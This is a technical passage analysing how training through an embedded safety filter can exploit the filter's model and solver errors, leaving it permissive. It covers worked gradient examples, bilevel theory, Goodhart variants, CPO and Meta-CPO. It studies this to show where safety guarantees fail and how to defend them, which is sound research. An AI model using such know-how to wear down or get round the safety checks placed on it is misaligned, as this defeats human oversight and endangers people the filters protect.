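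Tightening the constraint by a further 0.04 removes the remaining violation. The gap becomes 0.04 − (u − θ)², which is never negative within the step limit, so every permitted action satisfies u² ≤ 1. At θ = 1, the filter now returns 0.98. Training that starts there raises θ to 1.2, where the filter returns 1, the largest safe action, so training can gain nothing more. At θ = 1.2, however, u = 1 is the only action that satisfies both the tightened constraint and the step limit, and a slightly higher θ would leave none. Training that exploits a filter's excess caution may therefore end at a point where the filter's problem is barely solvable.

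### What can cancel the incentive

A cost on true violations in the outer objective cancels the incentive if the cost is large enough. In the example, let

J = u − c · max(0, u² − 1).

Just above u = 1, each unit increase in u adds 1 to the score and subtracts a penalty of 2c. The weight c must therefore be at least 0.5, the multiplier of the true constraint, to keep the best score from lying above the limit. With c = 0.4, the best score is at u = 1.25, and training still moves θ from 0.8 to 0.5. A penalty on the squared violation leaves some violation at any finite weight because its slope is zero at the limit.

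The penalty must be based on the true constraint. A penalty based on ĝ would always be zero, because the filter enforces ĝ ≤ 0. Penalizing the filter's corrections, the usual remedy for policies that rely too much on their filters, can make the problem worse if θ adjusts the filter itself. In the example, the squared correction (3 − u*)² falls from 3.90 at θ = 0.8 to 0.16 at θ = 0.2, so this penalty further rewards a lax filter.

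*Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (2025) presents a learning algorithm that adjusts the coefficients of barrier functions to improve performance. The cost includes a penalty for constraint violations, but according to the paper, this penalty accounts for safety only indirectly. Each update also keeps the coefficients between 0 and 1, the range in which the barrier functions remain valid, so their validity does not depend on the size of the penalty.

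Penalizing constraint violations can make learned constraints too strict, as experiments in *decision-focused learning* show. In decision-focused learning, a model predicts unknown parameters of an optimization problem and is trained on the quality of the resulting decisions. Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints*, trained models to predict constraint parameters with a weighted average of two losses. One penalizes predictions that rule out the true best decision, so using it alone encourages loose constraints, which rule out very little. The other penalizes predictions whose resulting decision violates the true constraints. Without the first loss, it can produce constraints too strict to allow a useful decision, such as a knapsack capacity too small for any item.

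Mandi and colleagues tested three tasks: packing a knapsack with unknown item weights, packing one with unknown capacities, and buying ores of unknown metal content to make brass. Models trained only to predict accurately led to infeasible decisions in 33%, 60% and 53% of test cases. Training with a weight of 0.8 on the violation loss reduced these rates to 6%, 4% and 18%, but the feasible decisions were further from optimal. They could compute the violation loss because their training data contained the true parameters, which a robot's training data may lack.

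Wang, Van Parys and Stellato compare networks that differ only in their training objective. A vendor orders two products before knowing the demand, and a network trained on the resulting cost predicts that demand. Each decision comes with a certificate, which is a promised ceiling on its cost. When the network was trained on average cost alone, the true cost exceeded the ceiling about 38% of the time. When training also penalized the worst outcomes, the rate fell to about 27%. For methods that put a safety set around the prediction and tuned its size on held-out data, the rate was about 10%. Without a safety margin, the true cost would often exceed the ceiling however the network was trained, so the 38% doesn't measure the effect of the incentive alone. But the fall to 27% suggests that a penalty can offset part of the incentive without removing it.

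Regularization penalizes distance from a trusted setting, so it limits how far θ moves whether or not the move is safe. Suppose the penalty in the worked example is (ρ/2)(θ − 0.8)². With ρ = 10, training stops at about θ = 0.76, where u is 1.04, slightly worse than at the start. With ρ = 3, the incentive to lower θ exceeds the penalty's pull at every θ below 0.8, so θ keeps falling as before.

The term is also zero if θ does not affect e, as with a policy in Lee and colleagues' simulations. Freezing the filter's coefficients does not remove θ's effect on e if the error varies across the states or actions the policy can reach.

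### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the best of several uncertain options produces a related effect without any gradient. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that if a decision maker picks the option with the highest estimated value, its true value will on average be lower than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This bias arises because overestimating an option makes it more likely to be picked. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias from Jensen's inequality and relates it to overfitting in machine learning.

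The uncertain quantity in a filter may be its limit. Suppose the true limit is 1, and an optimizer compares filter settings whose limits have independent normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. If a higher limit always gives a higher score, the optimizer selects the highest limit, which averages about 1.08 among three settings and 1.20 among thirty. The selected setting is usually too permissive, even though each setting is equally likely to be too cautious, and comparing more settings makes the selected one more permissive on average.

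In a correction to their original figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because the errors then determine fewer of the choices. A filter's errors should likewise matter most among policies whose scores would be about equal if the filter were accurate.

Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, studied the same selection effect with errors in a constraint. Their theoretical example has two decision variables, u and v, each between 0 and 1. The true constraint is u + v ≤ 1, but the learned one is only v ≤ 1, so it understates the danger by u. They tighten the learned constraint by a margin large enough to cover this error at a chosen share of random points, such as 90%. Every objective favours a large v, so the optimizer always chooses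 a point on the edge of the permitted set. Some objectives also favour a small u and lead to a safe corner, while others favour a large u and lead to an unsafe one. Changing the mix of objectives can make the share of unsafe decisions anything from 0 to 100%, while the margin still covers exactly the intended share of random points.

They found the same problem in simulations of a methane reactor, a chemical plant and a water network. Without a margin, 49%, 37% and 51% of the optimizer's decisions violated the true constraint. With a margin that covered about 90% of random points, the rates were still 49%, 35% and 49%. In a further test on the reactor and the plant, coverage at the chosen decisions fell as low as 17%.

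Thind and colleagues tested whether the low coverage simply reflected a learned constraint that is inaccurate near its boundary by comparing the optimizer's choices with random points equally close to the boundary. In almost every run, the margin covered a smaller share of the optimizer's choices than of the random points, by 12 to 70 percentage points. When they added a penalty that pulled the optimizer toward a safe interior point, coverage rose to 100% in 28 of 30 runs, which fits the prediction that errors bring no gain where the constraint doesn't bind. They had also fitted the learned constraints to overestimate danger at most training points, so a general permissive bias cannot explain the violations.

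The learned constraint stayed fixed in these tests, so they demonstrate selection by a single optimizer rather than exploitation by an outer one. Training a policy through a fixed filter is similar, though, because it also searches for high scores among whatever the filter permits.

### Variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once someone optimizes for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, three of which can operate in an embedded filter without an adversary.

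In the *regressional* variant, a proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for noise, as in the choice among thirty noisy limits. In the *extremal* variant, selection moves the system out of the region where the proxy was accurate. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a low-degree polynomial that fits well in the observed region but not where selection leads, because higher-order terms matter there. In the worked example, the proxy is a tangent line, and ascent increases the distance u − θ and therefore the squared term that the tangent leaves out.

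*Causal* variants involve an intervention. In metric manipulation, for example, someone sets the measure directly without changing the goal, as when a teacher alters test scores. An outer optimizer that lowers q does the same to the filter, because it changes ĝ but not the lead vehicle's braking. The *adversarial* variant requires another agent with its own goals, so it isn't exploitation as defined here.

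The harm from the noise depends on its distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a proxy equal to a goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, the harm is weak. If extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme values of the goal, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options, so further selection makes the outcome worse. By analogy, a filter that is slightly wrong everywhere might be less dangerous under optimization than one that is nearly perfect except for a few large errors, even if both have the same average error.

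### What the gradient adds, and where it is only local

The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law explain why optimization tends to find errors. The gradient argument shows which errors training will enlarge and how fast. It also applies without noise or uncertainty, as in the worked example, where θ still moves toward the permissive side. It predicts that training will leave errors at slack constraints unchanged unless the parameters that control them also affect something else.

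But a gradient describes only small changes around the current setting. The multiplier changes with θ, so the initial slope is a poor guide to the total effect of a large change. In the example, the slope is −0.28 at θ = 0.8 but −12 at θ = 0.2. Below about θ = 0.17, the filter's limit exceeds the proposal of 3, so the filter stops correcting and the slope becomes zero. A zero slope can therefore mean that the filter is accurate, as at θ = 1, or that the optimizer has nothing left to gain from the filter's error.

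The rest of the objective matters too. The term ∂J/∂θ may point the other way and outweigh the incentive. And a trained system meets many states with the same parameters, so what ascent responds to is the average

−E[λ ∂e/∂θ].

A change in θ may lower e where the multiplier is high and raise it elsewhere. P, defined earlier as the average permissive error at the filtered actions, weights all states equally, regardless of their multipliers, so it can stay level or even fall while training loosens the filter in the few states where loosening it most improves the outer objective.

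## What bilevel theory says about an inexact inner problem

The envelope formula assumes that the filter solves its own problem exactly. Real solvers stop once the error falls below a tolerance, so an outer optimizer might exploit the remaining error even if the filter's constraint is accurate. If the inner problem is well-behaved, the optimizer's gain is at most proportional to the solver's error, but otherwise it can be arbitrarily large even when the tolerance is tiny.

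### Strongly convex inner problems

Suppose the inner problem minimizes a smooth function ψ(u, θ) over u, without constraints. If ψ is strongly convex in u, meaning its curvature is at least some μ > 0 in every direction, it has exactly one minimizer, u*(θ).

The hypergradient is the gradient of the outer objective J with respect to θ, including the way u* responds to θ. Implicit differentiation, described earlier for projections, gives a formula for it. The slope of ψ with respect to u is zero at the minimizer for every θ, so small changes satisfy

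A du* + B dθ = 0,

where A contains the second derivatives of ψ with respect to u, and B describes how the slope changes with θ. Solving for du* and applying the chain rule gives the hypergradient

h = −BᵀA⁻¹∇J.

A program cannot evaluate this formula exactly, because it does not have u*. It uses the solver's answer ũ instead, along with a vector q̃ that approximately solves Aq = ∇J, and computes h̃ = −B(ũ)ᵀq̃. Ehrhardt and Roberts (2023), in *Analyzing Inexact Hypergradients for Bilevel Learning*, prove that

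‖h̃ − h‖ ≤ Kε + (‖B‖/μ)s + (L_B L_J/μ)ε².

In this bound, s is the remaining error in the linear system, and ε is the size of the slope of ψ at ũ divided by μ. The distance from ũ to u* cannot exceed ε. The constant is

K = L_J‖B‖/μ + L_A‖B‖‖∇J‖/μ² + L_B‖∇J‖/μ,

where L_A, L_B and L_J limit how fast A, B and ∇J change with u. For small errors, the squared term hardly matters, so the hypergradient error is at most roughly proportional to the two solver errors. A program can compute the bound while it runs if it knows μ and the other constants. While the bound is smaller than the hypergradient itself, a small step along h̃ still raises J.

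Low curvature weakens the guarantee. For example, suppose ψ = ½μu² − θu and J = −½(u − 1)², and the solver stops when the slope of ψ is within 0.001 of zero. If μ = 1, the action and the hypergradient are each off by at most 0.001. If μ = 0.01, the action can be off by 0.1 and the hypergradient by 10. The action error grows because, when μ is small, the slope of ψ is small even far from its minimum. The hypergradient error grows faster because the minimizer also moves further when θ changes. If the curvature also varies with u, the L_A term adds another factor of 1/μ, so for a fixed stopping slope the hypergradient error can grow like 1/μ³.

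Ehrhardt and Roberts also prove that a common way of backpropagating through a solver, which reuses the final values of A and B at every step, is a special case of the same procedure, so the bound covers it too. The Jacobian-free method described earlier, by contrast, replaces an inverse matrix with the identity, so its derivative stays inexact even if the solver finds u* exactly.

By a similar argument, if J changes by at most L per unit of u, an inner error of ε changes the score by at most Lε. *Direct Search meets Frank-Wolfe* (2026) uses a bound of this kind for outer problems over polytopes (regions with flat faces). If an optimizer picks θ by its approximate score, that score can therefore exceed the best exact score by at most Lε. When an exact solver replaces the inexact one, the chosen θ scores at most 2Lε below the best. Under these conditions, a tighter tolerance lowers the limit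 on what training can gain from solver error.

### Weaker curvature and active constraints

Strong convexity rules out inner functions that have zero curvature at the minimum. In *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) study functions that grow at least in proportion to the pth power of the distance from the minimizer, where p = 2 is the strongly convex case. One of their examples is ψ = ¼u⁴ − u sin θ, whose minimizer is the cube root of sin θ. At θ = 0 the curvature at the minimizer is zero, so A has no inverse and the hypergradient formula is undefined. In this case, a solver that stops at a slope of 0.001 can be 0.1 away from the minimizer.

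The hypergradient can still exist if the outer objective is flat where the minimizer changes quickly. With J = u³, the score is sin θ, which is smooth. Wu and colleagues build their theory on conditions of this kind, but the computation needed to find a point with a hypergradient below ε grows roughly like ε⁻⁴ for p = 2 and ε⁻¹⁴ for p = 4. For general convex inner problems, they cite earlier work showing that the outer objective can be discontinuous and may have no stationary point.

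*Near-Optimal Convex Simple Bilevel Optimization with a Bisection Method* (2024) shows how the flatness of the inner function affects the score in a "simple" bilevel problem, where the outer level only chooses among the minimizers of one fixed inner function. It bounds how far an approximate solution's score can beat the true optimum. If the inner function grows like the square of the distance from its minimizers, the bound is proportional to the square root of the inner tolerance, so it shrinks to zero much more slowly than the tolerance does. For example, a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ permits a false gain of the order of 10⁻⁴.

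Most filters also have constraints in the inner problem. Phan and Wang (2025), in *Bridging Constraints and Stochasticity*, analyse strongly convex inner problems with linear constraints and noisy gradients. The outer objective then has kinks where a constraint switches between active and slack, so they aim for a weaker kind of stationary point, defined using an average of gradients over a small neighbourhood. The solver must compute both the solution and the multipliers accurately, because the multipliers indicate which constraints are active.

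Their method replaces the constraints with penalties whose weights are α⁻² and α⁻⁴, where α sets the target accuracy. Keeping the hypergradient bias to order α requires an inner error of order α³. To see why, suppose the multipliers are off by α³. The larger penalty weight turns this into a gradient error of order α⁻⁴ · α³ = α⁻¹. The curvature of the penalized problem is of order α⁻², so its minimizer shifts by about α⁻¹/α⁻² = α. Halving the bias therefore requires an inner solution about eight times as accurate. This rate is for a method that avoids second derivatives, so not every constrained filter necessarily needs such accuracy.

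### An accurate solution to the wrong problem

All these bounds compare the solver's answer with the exact solution of the filter's own problem, not with the solution under the true constraint, so they cover solver error but not model error. The earlier example with the tangent to u² had no solver error, yet training moved θ steadily toward the permissive side. When exploiting model error improves the outer objective, an accurate hypergradient moves θ in that direction more reliably than a noisy one does.

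*On Stability in Optimistic Bilevel Optimization* (2024) comes closer to addressing model error, because it replaces the functions in a bilevel problem with approximations. It gives conditions under which the optimal values of the approximate problems bound the true optimal value as the approximations improve. Such limits are of little use for a filter whose constraint has a fixed error, because running its solver for more iterations does not bring ĝ closer to g.

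### A small tolerance with a large effect

Beck, Bienstock and colleagues (2022), in *On a Computationally Ill-Behaved Bilevel Problem*, constructed an inner problem for which no bound proportional to the tolerance holds. They describe it as a game between a leader, who solves the outer problem, and a follower, who solves the inner one. The leader picks two numbers, x₁ and x₂, within given intervals and maximizes

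x₁ − 2yₙ₊₁ + yₙ₊₂.

The follower sees x₁ and x₂, and then picks n + 2 numbers to maximize

y₁ − yₙ(x₁ + x₂ − yₙ₊₁ − yₙ₊₂),

subject to these limits:

- y₁ + yₙ = ½
- yᵢ² ≤ yᵢ₊₁ for i from 1 to n − 1
- y₁, …, yₙ ≥ 0
- 0 ≤ yₙ₊₁ ≤ x₁ and −x₂ ≤ yₙ₊₂ ≤ x₂.

The chain of squares forces yₙ to be positive. If yₙ were zero, the last link would force yₙ₋₁ to be zero, and so on down to y₁, so y₁ + yₙ could not equal ½. Since yₙ is positive, the follower's objective is worse whenever the bracket in it is positive. The follower therefore sets yₙ₊₁ = x₁ and yₙ₊₂ = x₂, which makes the bracket zero. This response is unique, and it gives the leader an objective value of x₂ − x₁.

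However, yₙ can be extremely small, because each link allows the next number to be the square of the one before. With n = 6 and y₁ close to ½, the chain runs through about ¼, 1/16, 1/256 and 1/65,536, and ends with y₆ at about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Now suppose the solver accepts small violations of the nonlinear limits. The follower can set y₁ = ½, continue the squares up to yₙ₋₁ and then set yₙ = 0. Only the last link fails, and it fails by

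yₙ₋₁² = 2^(−2^(n−1)).

For n = 6 this is 2⁻³², well within a tolerance of 10⁻⁸. When yₙ = 0, the bracket disappears from the follower's objective, so every permitted choice of yₙ₊₁ and yₙ₊₂ is equally good for the follower, but the leader's score depends strongly on that choice.

Let x₁ range from 1 to 10 and x₂ from 1 to 2. An *optimistic* solution assumes the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and a *pessimistic* one assumes the opposite.

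| Follower's response | Leader's score | Leader's best choice of (x₁, x₂) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: yₙ₊₁ = x₁, yₙ₊₂ = x₂ | x₂ − x₁ | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Within tolerance, optimistic: yₙ₊₁ = 0, yₙ₊₂ = x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | (10, 2) | 12 |
| Within tolerance, pessimistic: yₙ₊₁ = x₁, yₙ₊₂ = −x₂ | −x₁ − x₂ | (1, 1) | −2 |

If x₁ can be as large as 1,000, the optimistic value rises to 1,002 while the exact value stays at 1. Tightening the tolerance doesn't shrink this error until it falls below 2^(−2^(n−1)), and adding one more link to the chain squares that threshold.

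The optimistic solution is a false optimum, the kind an exploiting optimizer would reach. The leader chooses x₁ = 10 because the inexact response makes that choice appear to score best. If the follower then responds exactly, the leader's score is 2 − 10 = −8, far worse than the 1 it could have had.

The example has few of the features that usually signal trouble. The leader's problem is linear, and none of the leader's constraints involves the follower's decision. The follower's permitted set is convex and bounded, and the follower's solution is unique. With n = 6, the follower's problem has only 8 variables and 16 constraints, whose coefficients are all 1. But the follower's objective is nonconvex because it multiplies variables together, and general solvers for nonconvex problems can guarantee a global solution in finite time only if they accept a positive tolerance. Beck and colleagues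 leave open whether a convex inner problem could behave as badly.

This can happen even when the follower's response is feasible. With x = (10, 2) and n = 6, a follower that obeys every limit exactly but plays yₙ₊₁ = 0 and yₙ₊₂ = 2 loses only 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ from its own objective. A solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ on the objective could also return that response. The leader's score then differs by 20 from its score under the optimal response, though the two responses are almost equally good for the follower.

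For problems with convex inner levels, *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026) recommends checking the outer optimizer's result by fixing the outer variable, solving the inner problem again more accurately, and evaluating all the outer objectives and constraints with the new inner solution. In Beck and colleagues' example, this would expose the score of −8 only if the second solve were accurate enough, because solving again with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ could return the same false response.

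### Linear problems and robust responses

If both levels are linear, solver errors do much less damage. Beck and colleagues consider an approximate solution that violates the constraints by at most ε, with a follower's response within ε of optimal and similarly accurate multipliers. They prove that some exactly feasible solution lies within a constant times ε of it, and that the two solutions' scores also differ by at most a constant times ε. The approximate score can therefore exceed the true optimum by at most an amount proportional to the tolerance. The constants depend on the problem's coefficients and may still be large, because the proof only limits how many digits are needed to write them.

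Another approach protects the leader against a follower that may be slightly suboptimal. *Near-optimal robust bilevel optimization* (Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne, 2019) defines a near-optimal set, which contains every feasible response whose objective value is within a tolerance τ of the follower's best. The leader's decision must then satisfy the leader's own constraints for every response in that set.

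In their illustration, the leader chooses the smallest possible x ≥ 0, subject to y ≥ 1 − x/10. The follower makes y as large as it can, up to 1 + x/10. With an exact follower, x = 0 works, because the follower plays y = 1. With τ = 0.1, the follower might play 0.9 instead, which breaks the leader's constraint. The worst response for any x is 1 + x/10 − 0.1, so the leader needs

1 + x/10 − 0.1 ≥ 1 − x/10,

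which gives x ≥ 0.5. The leader pays 0.5 for protection against an error of 0.1. If τ is too large, no decision may satisfy the robust constraints at all.

A second version, which evaluates the leader's objective at the worst near-optimal response, addresses the failure in Beck and colleagues' example. With τ = 10⁻⁸ and n = 6, the near-optimal set includes yₙ₊₁ = x₁ and yₙ₊₂ = −x₂ for every choice in the table's intervals. The robust leader therefore maximizes −x₁ − x₂ and picks (1, 1). With an exact follower, this choice scores 0, compared with 1 for the optimum and −8 for the optimistic choice.

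The method of Besançon and colleagues, which predates the counterexample, assumes that the follower satisfies its own constraints exactly, so it covers a different solver error. It works here only because a slightly suboptimal follower has the same freedom as a slightly infeasible one. If a filter's solver may violate ĝ ≤ 0 by some tolerance, the constraint also needs a margin of at least that size.

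### Which filters resemble which case

A filter with a closed-form solution has no solver error beyond rounding, so any permissive error in it is model error. Two such filters are the single acceleration ceiling in the cruise-control example and a blend of a proposal and a fallback action.

Projection filters with several linear limits come close to the favourable case. The objective ½‖u − u⁰‖² has a curvature of exactly 1 in every direction at every state, so two clearly different safe actions cannot both be nearly optimal. But if the limits' normals are nearly parallel, the multipliers and the derivatives with respect to the limits become sensitive to small errors. A filter that minimizes the sum of absolute changes instead of squared changes solves a linear program, so the linear result is the closest match.

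Filters that plan many steps ahead through nonlinear dynamics are more like the counterexample. The chain of squares resembles a disturbance that shrinks at each simulated step until it falls below the solver's tolerance, even though a later constraint still depends on whether it is zero. A learned constraint can also make the inner problem nonconvex. These structural similarities don't imply that such a filter will fail in the same way. The damage in the counterexample also required a choice that hardly affected the inner objective but strongly affected the outer one.

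The optimistic case also assumes that when several inner solutions are equally good, the solver returns the one that is best for the outer objective. A solver has no built-in tendency to do this. But if θ affects the solver's starting point, as it does by design in meta-learning, training can select values of θ for which the solver happens to stop at an answer that scores well on the outer objective.

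### The constrained update in CPO

Meta-CPO, a method for safe meta-reinforcement learning, puts a chain of approximate safety constraints inside an outer optimization. Its building block is CPO, which Achiam, Held and colleagues developed in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) for policies with thousands of parameters.

CPO limits a policy's expected total cost, which might be the number of time steps a robot spends in an unsafe area. It tests each proposed change to the policy's parameters rather than individual actions. An expected-cost limit is weaker than the filters discussed so far, because a policy can satisfy it and still sometimes enter the unsafe area. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns that Lagrangian methods, which also limit expected cost, should not be confused with a hard safety filter.

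Let J_C be the policy's expected cost and d its limit. Evaluating J_C exactly for a new policy would require running that policy. CPO instead uses a surrogate, which estimates the change in cost from the states the old policy visited, as if the new policy would visit the same ones. To keep the surrogate accurate, CPO restricts the new policy to a *trust region*, where the average KL divergence between the old and new policies (a measure of how much their action probabilities differ) is at most a small number δ.

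Achiam and colleagues prove that if an update satisfies both limits, the new policy's true cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γM/(1 − γ)².

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later costs count, and M is the new policy's largest expected cost advantage in any state. An action's cost advantage is how much more cost it leads to than the old policy would on average.

With δ = 0.01, M = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the bound allows an excess of about 1.3. With γ = 0.99, it allows about 140. If cost is at most 1 per time step, the discounted total can't exceed 100 when γ = 0.99, so the bound excludes nothing. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends CPO's analysis to another constraint, also notes that the bounds loosen as γ approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks to match. Neither its bounds nor CPO's include the error from estimating costs with a finite number of trajectories.

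Even the surrogate problem is too expensive to solve for a neural network, so CPO linearizes it. For a parameter change Δ, the practical update solves

maximize rᵀΔ, subject to c + aᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ,

where r is the gradient of the reward, a is the gradient of the cost, c is the current cost minus the limit, and H approximates the KL divergence near the old policy. *CSPO* (2026), a more recent method for safe reinforcement learning, describes CPO in the same way, with first-order approximations of reward and cost. The violation bound applies to the surrogate problem before this linearization, so the practical update doesn't inherit it automatically.

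Suppose a one-parameter policy has a cost of 9 + 2Δ + 5Δ² and a limit of 10. The linearized constraint, 9 + 2Δ ≤ 10, allows Δ = 0.5, where the true cost is 11.25. The gap, meaning the linearized cost minus the true cost, is −1.25. A trust region of |Δ| ≤ 0.2 would limit the gap to −0.2 at worst.

CPO also has a backtracking line search, which shortens a proposed step until it satisfies sample estimates of the surrogate constraints. If the surrogate matched the true cost in this example, halving the step to 0.25 would give a cost of about 9.8, and the search would accept it. The line search can therefore catch errors from the linearization, but not errors in the surrogate itself, because it uses the old policy's trajectories and doesn't run the new policy.

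When no permitted step exists, CPO takes a recovery step that only reduces cost. It can also tighten the constraint by adding to the cost a learned estimate of how likely the agent is to enter an unsafe state soon. Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots that earned reward for running in a circle wider than the safe area, or for collecting apples while avoiding bombs. In all experiments, CPO drove the constrained cost almost directly to its limit. The constraint was therefore binding, and its errors affect the score only when it binds. Policies trained without the added cost came close to satisfying the true constraint, and adding it almost eliminated the remaining error.

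### Meta-CPO

*Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming* (Cho and Sun, 2023) combines CPO with meta-learning. The outer parameters θ are a policy's starting weights. For each training task i, the learner starts from φ_i⁰ = θ and makes five successive CPO updates, each based on new trajectories, to reach φ_i⁵. The outer level then makes a CPO update to θ to improve the adapted policies' average reward over five sampled tasks, subject to a limit on their average cost. Like the inner updates, this update linearizes the cost constraint.

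The hypergradient passes through all five inner updates, so by the chain rule each task contributes a product of five derivatives, dφ¹/dφ⁰ up to dφ⁵/dφ⁴, multiplied by the reward gradient after adaptation. These derivatives come from a *differentiable convex layer*, a software component that solves a convex program and then differentiates the program's optimality conditions, much like the implicit differentiation of a projection filter. Errors in the derivatives can compound. If each derivative were a single number 10% too large, their product would be 61% too large.

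The derivatives also include changes in the constraint, because the cost gradient a and the excess c depend on the current parameters φᵏ, which depend on θ. Changing θ therefore moves the boundary of the permitted updates, whereas in a projection filter with fixed coefficients the boundary in a given state stays the same. If some starting weights make the linearized constraint understate the cost of the next five steps, and the larger steps this permits earn more reward, the envelope formula predicts a push toward those weights.

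The outer cost limit works against this push because it applies after adaptation. If the inner errors raise the adapted policies' sampled cost above the limit, the outer update has to reduce it. This resembles the penalty on true violations discussed earlier. But the limit applies to an average over tasks, so with a limit of 10, four tasks with a cost of 8 each can offset one with a cost of 18. The outer constraint is also linearized, which can make it permissive.

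The bounds for inexact hypergradients don't directly cover this design. Each inner update maximizes a linear function, which has no curvature, and the trust region is a curved constraint, unlike the linear ones that Phan and Wang analyse. With the simpler trust region described below and a slack cost constraint, the solution is

Δ = √(2δ) r/‖r‖.

Its sensitivity to a perpendicular change in the reward gradient r is √(2δ)/‖r‖. If √(2δ) is 0.1, the sensitivity is 0.1 when r has length 1, but 10 when r has length 0.01. Small errors in the estimated gradient therefore matter most when a policy is close to the best it can do on a task, where the gradient is small.

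Cho and Sun replaced the KL divergence with the Euclidean distance between parameter vectors because the software layer handles only a limited number of parameters and rules out the usual shortcuts for computing with H. But the same Euclidean distance can correspond to very different KL divergences. For a policy that draws actions from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, moving the mean by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.1²/(2σ²), which is 0.005 for σ = 1 but 0.5 for σ = 0.1. A fixed Euclidean limit may therefore let a nearly deterministic policy change far more than CPO's theory permits.

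Cho and Sun acknowledge that the replacement can compromise CPO's guarantee of steady improvement, and they use several inner updates to reduce the problem. They also describe a backtracking line search for both the cost constraint and the divergence, which could reject oversized changes if it still measures KL divergence. But their hypergradient formula differentiates the convex program but not the line search, so if the search shortens a step, the derivative may be for an update that the policy did not make. Their theoretical safety argument extends CPO's analysis to the outer level, so it has the same gap between the surrogate problem and the linearized update.

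They tested the method on three simulated tasks:

- In Point-Circle, a robot earned reward for running in a circle while staying inside a safe region. The circle's radius was between 1.0 and 1.5 in training and between 2.0 and 2.5 in testing.
- In Car-Circle-Hazard, a car also had to avoid hazards. There were 3 to 7 of them in training and 7 to 12 in testing, and the cost limit fell from 10 to 5.
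- In Point-Button, a robot had to touch one button and avoid the others, along with hazards. The numbers of buttons and hazards rose from between 3 and 6 to between 6 and 10.

The policy networks were small, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. Cho and Sun trained each method with three random seeds and plotted the mean return and cost with standard errors. They compared Meta-CPO with ordinary CPO and two versions of TRPO (a related algorithm without cost constraints), one meta-trained and one not. TRPO achieved high returns but violated the limits, and CPO was unstable in testing. On Car-Circle-Hazard, Meta-CPO adapted to the tighter limit, while the other methods were unstable or failed to meet it.

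These results are evidence against severe exploitation on the tested tasks, because large permissive errors in the final updates would tend to push the cost above the limit, but they can't rule out a smaller effect. Cho and Sun didn't report the linearization error, which is the difference between the cost that each linearized constraint predicted and the cost of the updated policy. The cost curves combine this error with the corrections made by the line search and the outer constraint. The curves could look the same if meta-training made the inner constraints gradually more permissive while the outer constraint held the average cost down. The comparison methods don't isolate the effect either, because ordinary CPO has no outer level and neither version of TRPO has a cost constraint to exploit.

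## Filters that linearize the constraint on actions

CPO and Meta-CPO linearize a limit on a policy's average cost. Many filters instead linearize a constraint on each action, because projecting onto a flat boundary takes only a few arithmetic operations. The linear constraint can be wrong because the true constraint is nonlinear in the action, or because the linear model omits something that changes with the state. In both cases, the error depends on the states the policy visits and the actions it takes, so training can influence it.

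### The safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, introduced an early filter of this kind, which they called a safety layer. It keeps measured quantities, such as the temperature in a data centre, below fixed limits. Let cᵢ(x) be the value of quantity i in state x, and Cᵢ its limit. A small neural network takes the state and outputs a vector aᵢ(x), and the filter predicts the value one step later as

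cᵢ(x′) ≈ cᵢ(x) + aᵢ(x)ᵀu.

The prediction can depend on the state in a complicated way, but it is linear in the action u. Before reinforcement learning began, Dalal and colleagues fitted the network by least squares to 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Continuing to fit the network during training brought no benefit, so they left it fixed.

Keeping the prediction below Cᵢ gives the linear limit aᵢᵀu ≤ Cᵢ − cᵢ(x). With one active limit, the correction is the projection formula derived earlier, and it takes three lines of code. With several limits, the layer computes an overshoot for each,

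tᵢ = max(0, (aᵢᵀu⁰ + cᵢ − Cᵢ)/‖aᵢ‖²),

and corrects only for the largest, returning u* = u⁰ − tᵢaᵢ. This matches the true projection if no more than one limit is active. Dalal and colleagues consider that reasonable for a robot among obstacles, because only one obstacle is the closest at any time.

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, the policy set the velocity of a ball, which had to follow a jumping target without leaving an interval or a cube of side 1. In the others, it controlled the thrust of a spaceship, which had to reach a target without touching the walls. The filter's limits were 0.1 inside the true ones for the ball and 0.05 inside for the spaceship. Over ten training runs per task, the filtered policies never violated a constraint. Policies without the filter often did, even when the researchers penalized coming near the boundary and tried six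 widths for the penalized zone.

The count of zero covers all of training, so violations did not rise as the policies improved. But Dalal and colleagues did not measure the gap, and the margins would hide any growth in permissive error that stayed below 0.1 or 0.05. Exploiting such errors would also have brought little extra reward in these tasks. The ball's target always stayed between 0.2 and 0.8, well inside the filter's limits of 0.1 and 0.9. In the spaceship tasks, touching a wall ended the episode before the ship could earn the 1,000 points for reaching the target, which works like a penalty on true violations.

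### What the linear model omits

The model has no term for changes that happen regardless of the action. A spaceship that is moving toward a wall keeps moving when its engines are off, but with u = 0 the model predicts that its distance from the wall will stay the same. Better fitting does not solve this. Suppose that in some state the measured quantity changes by d + βᵀu, where d is the drift. If the random actions in the data average zero, least squares gives a = β and leaves out d. The gap is then

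e = −d,

so the filter is permissive whenever the system drifts toward the limit, and the error grows in proportion to its speed.

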